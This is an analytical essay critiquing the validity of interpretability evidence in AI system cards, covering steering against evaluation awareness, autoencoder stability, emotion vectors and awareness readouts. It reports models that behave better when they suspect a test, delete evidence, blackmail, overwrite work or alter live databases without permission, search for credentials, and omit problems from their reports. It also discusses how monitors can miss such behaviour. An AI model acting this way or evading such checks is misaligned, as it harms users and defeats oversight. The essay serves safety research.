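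The controls, however, covered only part of the experiment. Anthropic gave the random features the same norm as the ten features under test, but it didn't standardise the norms of the four sentence-pair vectors. One of these, "Testing vs. Conversation", produced the card's most striking example. The model was playing an assistant that had shared a company's proprietary techniques with students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence without the deletion being logged. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. With the vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence without writing any reasoning about whether it should.

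Anthropic called this suggestive evidence that unverbalized awareness had contributed to the refusal. It also offered two less interesting explanations. Steering might have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or might simply have made it reason worse. A vector might also mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. Anthropic thought this less likely because the paired prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. But one prompt in the "Testing vs. Conversation" pair describes an AI "having a conversation with a user", and steering away from testing pushes the model towards that description. This might make the model more obliging, regardless of what it represents about tests. A useful control would pair the conversation prompt with another description unrelated to testing.

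Results for Opus 4.6 were more mixed. In the audits, Anthropic found that "Testing vs. Conversation" had a moderate effect, while the other three test-related vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. One of those three came from the same contrast between "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario" that had increased several kinds of bad behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. A contrast that affects one model's behaviour may have little effect on the next model's, so developers need to repeat the experiment for each release.

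The Opus 4.6 card also includes what psychologists would call a manipulation check, a test of whether an experiment changed what it was meant to change. In the blackmail scenario, steering made the model write less about being tested, and its behaviour stayed good. Anthropic then used an activation oracle to look for awareness that the model hadn't put into words. Steering had substantially reduced this unstated awareness, but a lot remained. If the oracle is right, the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it no longer represented the scenario as a test.

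For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that all three vectors increased misaligned behaviour and reduced verbalized awareness. Its more detailed account is confusing because it contrasts the main effects with those of "the other evaluation awareness vectors". The same sentence appears in the Opus 4.6 card, where it makes sense because a single vector stood out. The increase in deception was small and came from slight changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

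### The control vector in the Opus 4.8 card

The most awkward result comes from Opus 4.8, where Anthropic suppressed the three test-related vectors on 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Suppressing each vector reduced verbalized awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. The control vectors had the same two effects to a lesser degree, except that, according to the card, one control reduced verbalized awareness about as much as the test-related vectors did.

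Steering with a vector about something unrelated can make the model mention tests less often, perhaps by making it write less carefully. Fewer mentions are therefore poor evidence that steering has removed the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic left a control called "Random Control 03" out of its chart of output quality because the model's output had degraded so badly. It doesn't say whether this was the control that reduced verbalized awareness. If it was, the reduction may have happened because broken text contains fewer remarks about anything.

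The evidence for an increase in misbehaviour is stronger, because Anthropic's exception concerns only verbalized awareness. If there were three controls and the labels on the vectors meant nothing, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three test-related vectors ranked above all three controls. That is moderate evidence of a real difference. The result also counts slightly against Anthropic's suggestion, made about Sonnet 4.5, that models behave well because they have written down their suspicion of a test. One control reduced such remarks as much as the test-related vectors did, apparently without increasing misbehaviour as much.

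The effect of a test-related vector has to be measured against the control vectors, not against the unsteered model. Suppose the average misbehaviour score is 1.5 without steering, 1.8 with a control vector and 2.1 with a test-related one. Half of the increase would then come from steering itself. Anthropic plots the real scores but doesn't print the numbers, so readers have to estimate this share from a chart.

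In the scenarios where misbehaviour increased most, the model's reasoning often identified a problem that its final response then ignored or omitted. The graders counted this as unfaithful reasoning or an important omission, and Anthropic tentatively concluded that evaluation awareness may make the model somewhat more honest and thorough. This kind of misbehaviour is less convincing evidence than some others, because a model that had trouble carrying a point from its reasoning into its response would look much the same. Steering along every direction measurably reduced output quality, most of all for "Monitoring Sensitivity", and Anthropic acknowledges that this confounds the results to some degree.

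The increase in cooperation with misuse is a stronger finding because it appeared in the audits of all four models. A general disturbance could still be part of the cause. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reported that steering open models in random directions made them comply with some harmful requests they would normally refuse. If refusals are that easy to disrupt, the comparison with controls matters most for this category.

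Anthropic could have learned more by reducing the strength of the suppression. From Opus 4.6 onwards, all these cards report suppression at 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the average size of an activation in the middle layer. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, that was roughly the highest strength at which broken output stayed negligible, but it was evidently too high for Opus 4.8. Results at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075 would show whether the behaviour gets worse before the writing does.

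Anthropic's cards usually offer some reassurance by comparing the steered model with others. For example, Sonnet 4.5 under suppression still behaved no worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison is informative about the scenarios tested, but it doesn't set an upper bound on how badly the model would behave if it took a situation to be real. Incomplete suppression makes the estimate of bad behavior too low, and general damage from steering makes it too high. Unless both are measured, a reader can't tell which error is larger.

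Even a perfect version of the experiment would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic points out that Opus 4.6 may recognise attempts at misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. A suspicious request in real use might trigger the same representation, and the model would refuse it there too. If so, suppressing the representation would remove a normal defence, and the resulting misbehaviour would exaggerate the gap between tests and deployment. To find out, researchers would need to know how active the representation is when real users make harmful requests.

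Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has no suppression experiment in its white-box section. Anthropic relies there on natural-language readouts, which it says show that the model is "internally aware" of various things. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version, was more cautious in the same card. It wrote that it was unclear whether models can act on evaluation awareness without verbalizing it, though there was some evidence that they can. Even a readout that plainly mentions a test can't settle that question by itself.

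### Destructive actions in Mythos Preview

For its experiments on destructive actions, Anthropic collected transcripts from its own coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken a drastic step without permission, such as overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each transcript just before the act and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

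Anthropic steered the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits. The vectors for frustration, "perfectionist" and "cautious" reduced destructive actions, while the vector for calm increased them. The common factor seems to be whether the model wrote a block of reasoning before acting. Vectors that reduced destructive actions made this more likely, and the model was generally less destructive after doing so.

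This is useful evidence about causes, but the emotional labels may not matter much. The "peaceful" vector might work by making the model move straight to the next step, as a "brisk" or "brief" vector might. Researchers could test this by making the model write a reasoning block in every run. If the emotion vectors then had little effect, they would mainly influence whether the model deliberates. Anthropic also tested many vectors and reported the three groups with reliable effects, so the result would be stronger if those groups had the same effects on transcripts not used to choose them.

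Anthropic checked whether the pattern appears without steering. Before destructive actions, positive emotion vectors were more active and negative ones less active than in otherwise similar transcripts. But in those comparison transcripts, the model next wrote a harmless block of reasoning. The two groups therefore differed in whether the model wrote out reasoning as well as in whether it did damage. A third group, in which the model went straight to a harmless action, would separate these two differences.

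The "unsafe and risky code" feature behaved differently. In the session where the model searched for credentials, steering the feature in either direction reduced the searching, but only steering it upward made the model refuse. In some other sessions, the effect was non-monotonic. A moderate increase made the bad action more common, and a larger one made it less common again.

A feature that represents both a risky idea and a negative feeling about it, as Anthropic proposes, could produce such a curve. Suppose the chance of a bad action is the chance that the model considers the action, multiplied by the chance that it then doesn't refuse. With invented numbers, these chances might be 20% and 90% under a weak push, 60% and 80% under a moderate push, and 80% and 10% under a strong push. The chance of a bad action would then rise from 18% to 48% and fall to 8%.

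The summary of an experiment can hide a curve like this. For the emotion and personality vectors, Anthropic charted the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This usefully cancels any general disturbance that both cause equally. But suppose a model searches for credentials in 60% of unsteered runs, 10% of runs with positive steering and 20% of runs with negative steering. The difference between the steered rates is only 10 percentage points, although steering in either direction reduced the behaviour by at least 40 points.

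"Unsafe and risky code" is still a reasonable label for a feature that responds to dangerous code, even though the curve is non-monotonic, because a model that represents code as dangerous can either run it or warn the user. But the label can't be read as a tendency to act unsafely, since a higher value doesn't always mean a greater inclination to do so. A monitor that raised alarms in proportion to this feature could give its highest scores to transcripts in which the model is about to refuse.

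To use the feature as a warning, developers would need to know which part of the curve applies in practice. Steering pushes every token by the same amount, whereas the feature's natural activity varies from token to token, so the strengths that caused refusals may be far outside its normal range. Anthropic could measure how much the feature varies in unsteered sessions and mark that range on the steering chart. Higher readings would suggest more risk if natural activity stays where the curve is rising, but a high reading would be ambiguous if that activity extends past the peak.

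For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out. The Mythos Preview experiments show why this finding could be worrying or encouraging. The model might be disregarding its own recognition of a problem, or the representation might only be too weak to trigger a refusal. Strengthening the representation in the transcripts where the model took these actions would help distinguish the two explanations.

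## Internal structure and reliability: is there one stable thing being measured?

Anthropic's steering experiments with the "unsafe and risky code" feature assume there is one such feature. If the company had retrained its sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point, the new dictionary might have contained the same feature, three narrower ones, or none that fit the label. Similarly, a probe may not be measuring one stable thing if its score jumps when someone rewords the prompt.

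In psychology, a measurement is reliable if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the day of the test. Internal structure is how the parts of a measure relate to one another. A questionnaire that asked "Are you worried?" in ten slightly different ways would be very reliable. But if the theory says that anxiety consists of worry and physical symptoms, the questionnaire couldn't show how the two relate, because it only asks about worry.

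An instrument that reads activations should give similar readings when the prompt is paraphrased or when the instrument is retrained with a different random seed. Its readings of related concepts should also be related in the expected ways. For example, a vector for fear should point in a similar direction to one for panic and in a different direction from one for joy. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for six types of deception gave very similar scores, which casts doubt on whether they were measuring six different things.

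Whether a change should be irrelevant to a reading depends on what the reading is supposed to mean. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user mentions an emotion, the matching vector is active in the early layers whether the user reports feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, its activation has dropped to near zero if the user reports not feeling it. If a developer claims to measure what the sentence means, the early and late readings should differ in this case, and agreement between them would count against the claim.

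### How much of a score comes from the wording

Suppose a probe for evaluation awareness reads two scenarios, a test and a real task, and a researcher writes each of them in three ways. These scores are invented:

| | Casual wording | Formal wording | Wording with headings and lists | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Real task | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The variance of the six scores is their average squared distance from the overall mean of 6, which is 46/6, or 7.67. It divides into three parts:

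7.67 = 1 (scenario) + 6 (wording) + 0.67 (remainder)

Each scenario's mean is 1 away from the overall mean of 6, so scenario contributes 1² = 1 to the variance. The wording means are 3, 0 and 3 away, so wording contributes (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The remainder arises because rewording doesn't shift both scenarios by the same amount. Wording therefore accounts for 78% of the variance, and the difference between scenarios, which the probe is supposed to detect, accounts for 13%.

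A reliability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from what the tester wants to measure. A single reading of a prompt in an unknown wording has a reliability of 1/7.67, or 0.13. A monitor with a cut-off of 5.5 would flag the real task in two of its three wordings and miss the test in one wording.

The same probe is much more reliable for comparing scenarios in matching wording. The general effect of wording then cancels, so only the remainder of 0.67 counts as error, and the coefficient rises to 1/(1 + 0.67), or 0.60. Averaging each scenario over ten randomly chosen wordings would give the same coefficient, because it divides the error of 6.67 by ten. A probe can therefore be reliable enough for an experiment with paired prompts but useless as an alarm on ordinary traffic, where users choose the wording.

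Cronbach and colleagues later developed this kind of analysis into generalizability theory. Its main practical benefit is showing where extra effort would help. If most of the variance came from the seed used to train a sparse autoencoder, adding prompts would help little, and the developer would have to train more autoencoders with different seeds.

High reliability doesn't make an instrument valid. For example, a deception probe that actually detects text length could give almost identical scores to every paraphrase of the same length.

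### Random labels and untrained networks

Even a stable, accurate reading may reveal more about the instrument than about the model. A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each of the thousands of entries in an activation, so with a few hundred training examples it can often learn any set of labels, including meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field published in November, recommend it for all probing studies. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, which they call a control task, and computes:

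selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts from 20 scenarios, ten of them tests and ten real tasks. A probe trained on half the transcripts classifies 95% of the other half correctly. The developer then assigns each scenario a random label, applies it to all of that scenario's transcripts, and trains a control probe on the new labels. If the control probe scores 90%, selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 percentage points. A probe can evidently learn a label for each of the 20 scenarios, so the original 95% is poor evidence that the first probe detects tests. If the control probe scored 55%, selectivity would be 40 points, and memorised scenarios could not explain the original 95%.

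Selectivity can't rule out confounders, though. Randomizing the labels removes their correlation with everything else, including length. If length predicts the real labels, a probe that detects length would do well on the real task and badly on the control task, so it would have high selectivity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a harsher check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original.

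A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the meaning in those descriptions must come from the text. The network still turns each word into numbers consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a word like "percent" even though the network has no concept of a percentage. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random copies still responded to only one word or a few.

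This matters more for some of Anthropic's features than for others. An untrained network might also produce a feature like "Colons after JSON field names in schemas", from the Sonnet 4.5 card. It is much less likely to produce "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", provided that the texts that activate this feature share a theme rather than a few words. Anthropic could show that they do by reporting how many different tokens activate each feature.

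*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) handicapped the autoencoder instead of the model. Some versions had half of their weights fixed at random values. In another, each feature's direction could move only a limited distance from a random starting direction. Compared with normal autoencoders, these versions scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on how well descriptions fitted the features, 0.69 versus 0.72 on finding a given concept in individual features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing what the model does.

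The result is a little less damning than it looks, because the limit on movement was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component of length up to 0.6. Two random directions in these models typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot. The experiment still shows that the usual scores barely change when researchers severely restrict what an autoencoder can learn.

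Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The best type recovered 43%. This is worrying for safety work because a state such as "deceiving an evaluator" is presumably rare in the text used to train an autoencoder.

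*Design Principles*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity framework, calls for four comparisons before anyone draws a conclusion from a score: with random vectors, with an untrained model, with a different task, and across random seeds. The steering experiments in system cards already include some comparisons with random or unrelated directions. Readers could apply the same comparisons to feature labels.

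### Another seed, another dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched the features in each pair twice, once by the weights that detect a feature and once by the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

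In a small model, Pythia 160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to odd characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other autoencoder might never have known such a feature was possible.

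The amount of overlap depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found that this older type was more stable. More training data also increases overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. A developer who reports only good reconstruction has therefore not shown that another training run would find the same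 features.

Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that features that change with the seed tend to lie in small regions of activation space that don't change, so different seeds divide the same region into different features. If so, a claim about a group of related features could be reliable even when a claim about any one of them isn't.

Anthropic's statement that its analysis of Sonnet 4.5 found no features for deception or secrecy depended on one dictionary. A second dictionary, trained with another seed, might have had such a feature among those that rose most during the model's training. Repeating the analysis with several dictionaries would take more work, but finding no such feature in any of them would be much more reassuring.

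Dictionary size matters as well as the seed. In feature splitting, a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That split is useful, but splitting can also hide a change in the model. For example, the average activity of a single deception feature might rise by 10 during training. If a larger dictionary divides it into ten features that each rise by 1, none of them may reach the top of a ranking by increase in activity, although the model's activations have changed by the same amount.

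Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature doesn't activate on some relevant examples because a more specific feature's direction includes part of the general feature's direction. In Barez and colleagues' example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. Similarly, a general deception feature might not activate when a coding agent falsifies test results if the dictionary has a separate feature for falsified test results. A monitor that relied only on the general feature would miss the falsification. Researchers can look for absorption by training a linear probe for the same concept and examining cases where the probe detects the concept but the feature doesn't activate.

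### The geometry of Anthropic's emotion vectors

Emotions are a good test of internal structure because psychologists already have a theory of how they relate to each other. Many describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror has much higher arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, covering 100 topics such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the character had to show the emotion through actions, thoughts and speech. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, and computed:

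vector for "afraid" = mean activation in the "afraid" stories − mean activation across all the emotions

Some of the vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions in which activations vary during emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from every vector. Their main findings were the same without this step.

The vectors have roughly the structure that the theory predicts. The vectors for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and the vectors for joy and sadness point in opposing ones. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26% of the variance between them. The second runs roughly from calm to intense emotions and accounts for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated 0.81 with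 the valence ratings and the second correlated 0.66 with the arousal ratings. These correlations correspond to about 66% and 44% shared variance, which is a good match for data from such different sources.

The pattern of similarities also stayed much the same across the 14 layers the researchers compared, especially from the early-middle layers onwards. They report that the vectors fall into ten sensible clusters, such as one for sadness, grief and melancholy. This is weaker evidence, because the clustering method returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contains that many.

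Sofroniew and colleagues present the geometry only as a sanity check, which seems right. They expect that a simple embeddings model, which converts text into vectors and does little else, might show a similar structure if given the stories or even just the emotion words. If fear had turned out to resemble joy, that would have cast serious doubt on the vectors. But the difference between them doesn't show how much of the structure comes from Sonnet 4.5 and how much from the way people write about emotions. Running the same analysis on an embeddings model and an untrained network would help separate the two.

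### Having an emotion and representing one

The geometry supports the claim that the model represents emotion concepts, but not that it has emotions, because both claims predict the same geometry. For example, people can rate "terrified" as unpleasant and intense while feeling calm.

The geometry doesn't even show whose emotion a vector represents. The researchers used dialogues between two speakers with different emotions to build one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly at right angles, so they measure different things, yet both sets have much the same internal structure. The vectors for the current speaker also hardly depend on whether that speaker is the user, the assistant or a character called "Person 1". The researchers found no special "sad" vector for the model itself.

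The readings also change between token positions, which is another difficulty for the stronger claim. In eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as a user who is excited about putting all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, readings just before the reply correlated only 0.11 with readings at the end of the user's message, but 0.87 with readings during the reply. The low correlation would make the readings a very unreliable measure of a lasting mood. It is consistent with Sofroniew and colleagues' interpretation that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, since the readings should then change when the speaker does.

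The researchers also looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, in dialogues where the character expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Testing only on held-out dialogues from the same source would not have revealed this.

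They conclude that the model represents emotion concepts in ways that affect its behaviour, and that this doesn't show that the model feels anything. The first claim also relies on steering experiments. This is a careful reading of the evidence. In a looser summary in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model "appears to be the most psychologically settled model we have trained", based on several methods, including analysis of its internal representations of emotion concepts.

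"Settled" describes a lasting trait, but the emotion vectors track something momentary. Many momentary readings could in principle be evidence of a lasting trait, much as a person's outbursts over a year are evidence of a bad temper. To make that argument, Anthropic would have to show that differences between models are large compared with differences between prompts, and that a reading of 0.1 means the same thing in each model, even though each model needs its own set of vectors.

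### Findings from earlier snapshots

A reading should also hold across snapshots if a developer uses it to describe the released model. Sofroniew and colleagues studied how the "desperate" vector was linked to blackmail in an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final, released snapshot recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The early snapshot was a sensible choice for studying how blackmail comes about, but nobody outside Anthropic uses it.

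Results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated, and the card gives the alignment assessment as one example of a section that includes behaviour from earlier snapshots. That section contains the white-box analyses, which Anthropic ran on various early versions. These are the findings outsiders are least able to check, and they are therefore also among the most likely to describe a model other than the final snapshot. Anthropic was using an early version internally by 24 February, six weeks before it published the card.

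Barez and colleagues warn that a probe or autoencoder trained on one snapshot of a model gets worse when researchers apply it to another, and that a model can keep an ability while changing the components that carry it out. These problems matter more the further the model's representations move during training. Much of the research they cite covers the early training of small models, when representations probably change most. Anthropic's autoencoder for Sonnet 4.5 also worked on other snapshots, which is encouraging, but good reconstruction doesn't show that each direction still has the same meaning.

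A small shift in the direction that represents a state can look like a change in the state itself. Suppose an early snapshot of a model represents calm along the direction (1, 0), and the final one represents it along (0.8, 0.6). A calm level of 5 gives the activation (5, 0) in the early snapshot and (4, 3) in the final one. Projecting these onto the old vector gives 5 and then 4, so a researcher would report that calm had fallen by a fifth, though only the direction had changed. Sofroniew and colleagues face this problem when they use one set of vectors to compare Sonnet 4.5 before and after it was trained to be an assistant. They state their assumption that the vectors keep their meaning, and cite the broadly similar readings in the two versions as support.

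The November 2026 review sets six standards for probing studies, which would improve most system cards:

- compare the probe with a control task;
- use the simplest probe that works;
- test whether the model uses what the probe reads;
- report how results vary across layers, and not only the best layer;
- keep evidence that information is present apart from evidence that it causes behaviour;
- check that the findings are stable across seeds and ways of splitting the data.

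The review also lists judging a model's alignment or safety as an inappropriate use of probe results. This rule is too strict for a misuse filter, because a developer can count the filter's errors, but it is reasonable for most claims about what a model believes or intends.

The sixth standard doesn't mention snapshots, even though the same review explains why they matter. Developers should add them for a release decision. Anthropic could take transcripts written by an early snapshot, run the released model over them without generating new text, and compare the readings token by token. It could also rebuild each vector on the released model and report its cosine similarity with the old one, which would be 0.8 in the example above. Because the released model would be reading another version's words, the comparison couldn't show what it represents when it chooses its own actions. But it would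 show whether "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" still responds to the same passages in the released model.

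## Relations to other variables: does the reading agree with independent evidence?

If the "guilt and shame" feature responded to the same passages in the released model, that would show that the reading is stable, but not that it is right. To check whether it is right, researchers have to compare it with evidence from outside the instrument, such as a second instrument, the model's behaviour or a known fact about its training.

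Psychologists distinguish several such comparisons. Convergent and discriminant evidence come from other measures, which should agree closely with the reading if they measure the same construct and less closely if they don't. Known-groups evidence comes from groups that should differ, like the churchgoers and non-attenders whom Thurstone and Chave compared. Criterion evidence comes from a trusted indication of whether the construct is present. Incremental evidence shows that a reading improves on information already available. A probe that flags only the transcripts in which a model writes "this looks like a test" may be very accurate, but it lacks incremental evidence because anyone could get the same result by reading the transcripts.

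### Campbell and Fiske's table

Two measures can agree because they share a method, even if they measure different things. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cited a 1934 study in which Kelley and Krey assessed schoolchildren's character by word association and by ratings from other pupils. The pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Apparently the ratings mostly reflected a general opinion of each child.

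A researcher who measures only one trait or uses only one method can't detect this problem. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a researcher applies a linear probe and a natural-language readout to the same transcripts. Each instrument measures whether the model represents the situation as a test and whether it represents the request as harmful. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

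| | Probe: test | Probe: harm | Readout: test | Readout: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: test | (0.80) | | | |
| Probe: harm | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Readout: test | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Readout: harm | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.75) |

The two instruments correlate at 0.35 on tests and 0.50 on harm, which is some convergent evidence. Both figures are higher than the correlations between measures that share neither a construct nor an instrument, which are 0.25 and 0.20. Campbell and Fiske thought the requirement that they be higher was almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it.

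Campbell and Fiske also required two measures of one construct to agree more than measures of different constructs made with the same instrument. Here the probe's score for tests correlates 0.60 with its score for harm and only 0.35 with the readout's score for tests. Perhaps both probe scores rise when the system prompt is long. The model may instead treat harmful requests as likely tests, but then the two constructs should also correlate strongly across instruments, and they don't. Their remaining requirement is that the constructs show the same pattern of relationships under every method, which takes at least three constructs to check.

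Agreement is more convincing when the methods have little in common. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. A probe and a readout applied to the same layer of the same model are fairly similar, since an oddity in the activation can affect both. A language model also produces the readout, and another language model usually grades it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a table of this kind for personality scales and used human ratings as its main criterion, because language-model judges might share biases with the models they judge.

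That study correlated scores across models, as did *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapted Campbell and Fiske's requirements to 56 benchmarks. A system card covers one model, so its author would have to correlate across transcripts or turns instead. Anthropic has the data for a table of these correlations but hasn't published one for evaluation awareness, although its card for Claude Mythos Preview contains several parts of one.

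### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its automated audits. It first used a language model to discard transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then ran an activation verbalizer on the colon after "Assistant", just before each reply, and graded the descriptions for signs of a test. A grader also checked whether the reply mentioned a test.

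Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. Counting every ambiguous turn as aware would raise the rate to 17.0%. The rate depends even more on the unit of counting. A majority of full investigations contained some unverbalized awareness, partly because some ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly. When Anthropic counted each conversation as the model saw it, 71.3% had none. Longer conversations create more opportunities for both real awareness and false positives from the instrument.

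As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for coding. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed unverbalized awareness, and none verbalized awareness. This is good known-groups evidence, because the rate in audits was more than twenty times as high, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

However, the two groups differ in many ways other than whether they are tests or real work. The audits involve blackmail, shutdowns and uranium sales, and staff coding sessions mostly don't, so an instrument that responded to dramatic content would also separate them. Anthropic acknowledges that spurious awareness could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

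*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, used better comparisons. It included real user traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and measured awareness stayed low there too. Claude also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just synthesised the compound in a lab. After rewriting, measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. The rewrites are stronger evidence than the coding control because they change the realism while keeping the task the same.

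The same study found a problem with discriminant validity. The method flagged two of 50 coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations. The readout evidently reflected the topic rather than the model's view of its own situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The 7.6% figure should be read with the same caution.

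Anthropic also compared alignment scores in scenarios that provoked more suspicion of a test with scores in the rest, and saw no obvious difference. If suspecting a test makes the model behave better, the first group should score better, other things being equal. But that group included the scenarios about shutdown and about discovering crimes, so the two groups weren't otherwise comparable. The result therefore doesn't support the measure, but it doesn't refute the theory either. The steering experiments are better evidence on the theory.

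### Correcting the rate for error

An instrument that makes mistakes gives the wrong rate even when the sample is large. Its sensitivity is the share of aware turns that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unaware turns that it flags. The observed rate combines both:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

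Suppose the sensitivity is 90%. If all seven flagged coding turns were mistakes and the instrument's error rate is the same in audits, the false-positive rate is 0.3% and the true rate is (7.6 − 0.3)/(90 − 0.3), or about 8.1%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the true rate falls to (7.6 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 3.1%. About 36% of the flagged turns would then be correct, compared with 96% at the 0.3% rate. A false-positive rate of 7.6% would account for the entire finding.

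The coding sessions suggest a low false-positive rate, but real conversations about self-harm, crime and shutdowns would give a more useful estimate. Even a flag in those conversations wouldn't necessarily be a false positive, because the model might wrongly suspect that a real user is testing it, and the instrument would then be reading the model correctly. The construct is the model's representation of the conversation, and whether the conversation really is a test is only a rough guide to that.

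The assumed sensitivity of 90% may also be too high. In the Opus 4.6 study, the readouts on a blackmail evaluation showed less awareness of testing than the model had stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from very long responses, and even the readouts from tokens next to the remark about testing often showed no sign of it. The Mythos Preview readings come from a different position, so they may not have this problem. But if sensitivity were 50%, the true rate would be about 14.7%, assuming the lower false-positive rate.

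Anthropic could estimate the verbalizer's sensitivity from its own data, because it recorded in which aware turns the model stated its awareness, in which the verbalizer detected it, and in which both happened. The share of stated cases that the verbalizer also detected would be a reasonable start, although unstated suspicions may be fainter and easier to miss.

### A probe that hardly agreed

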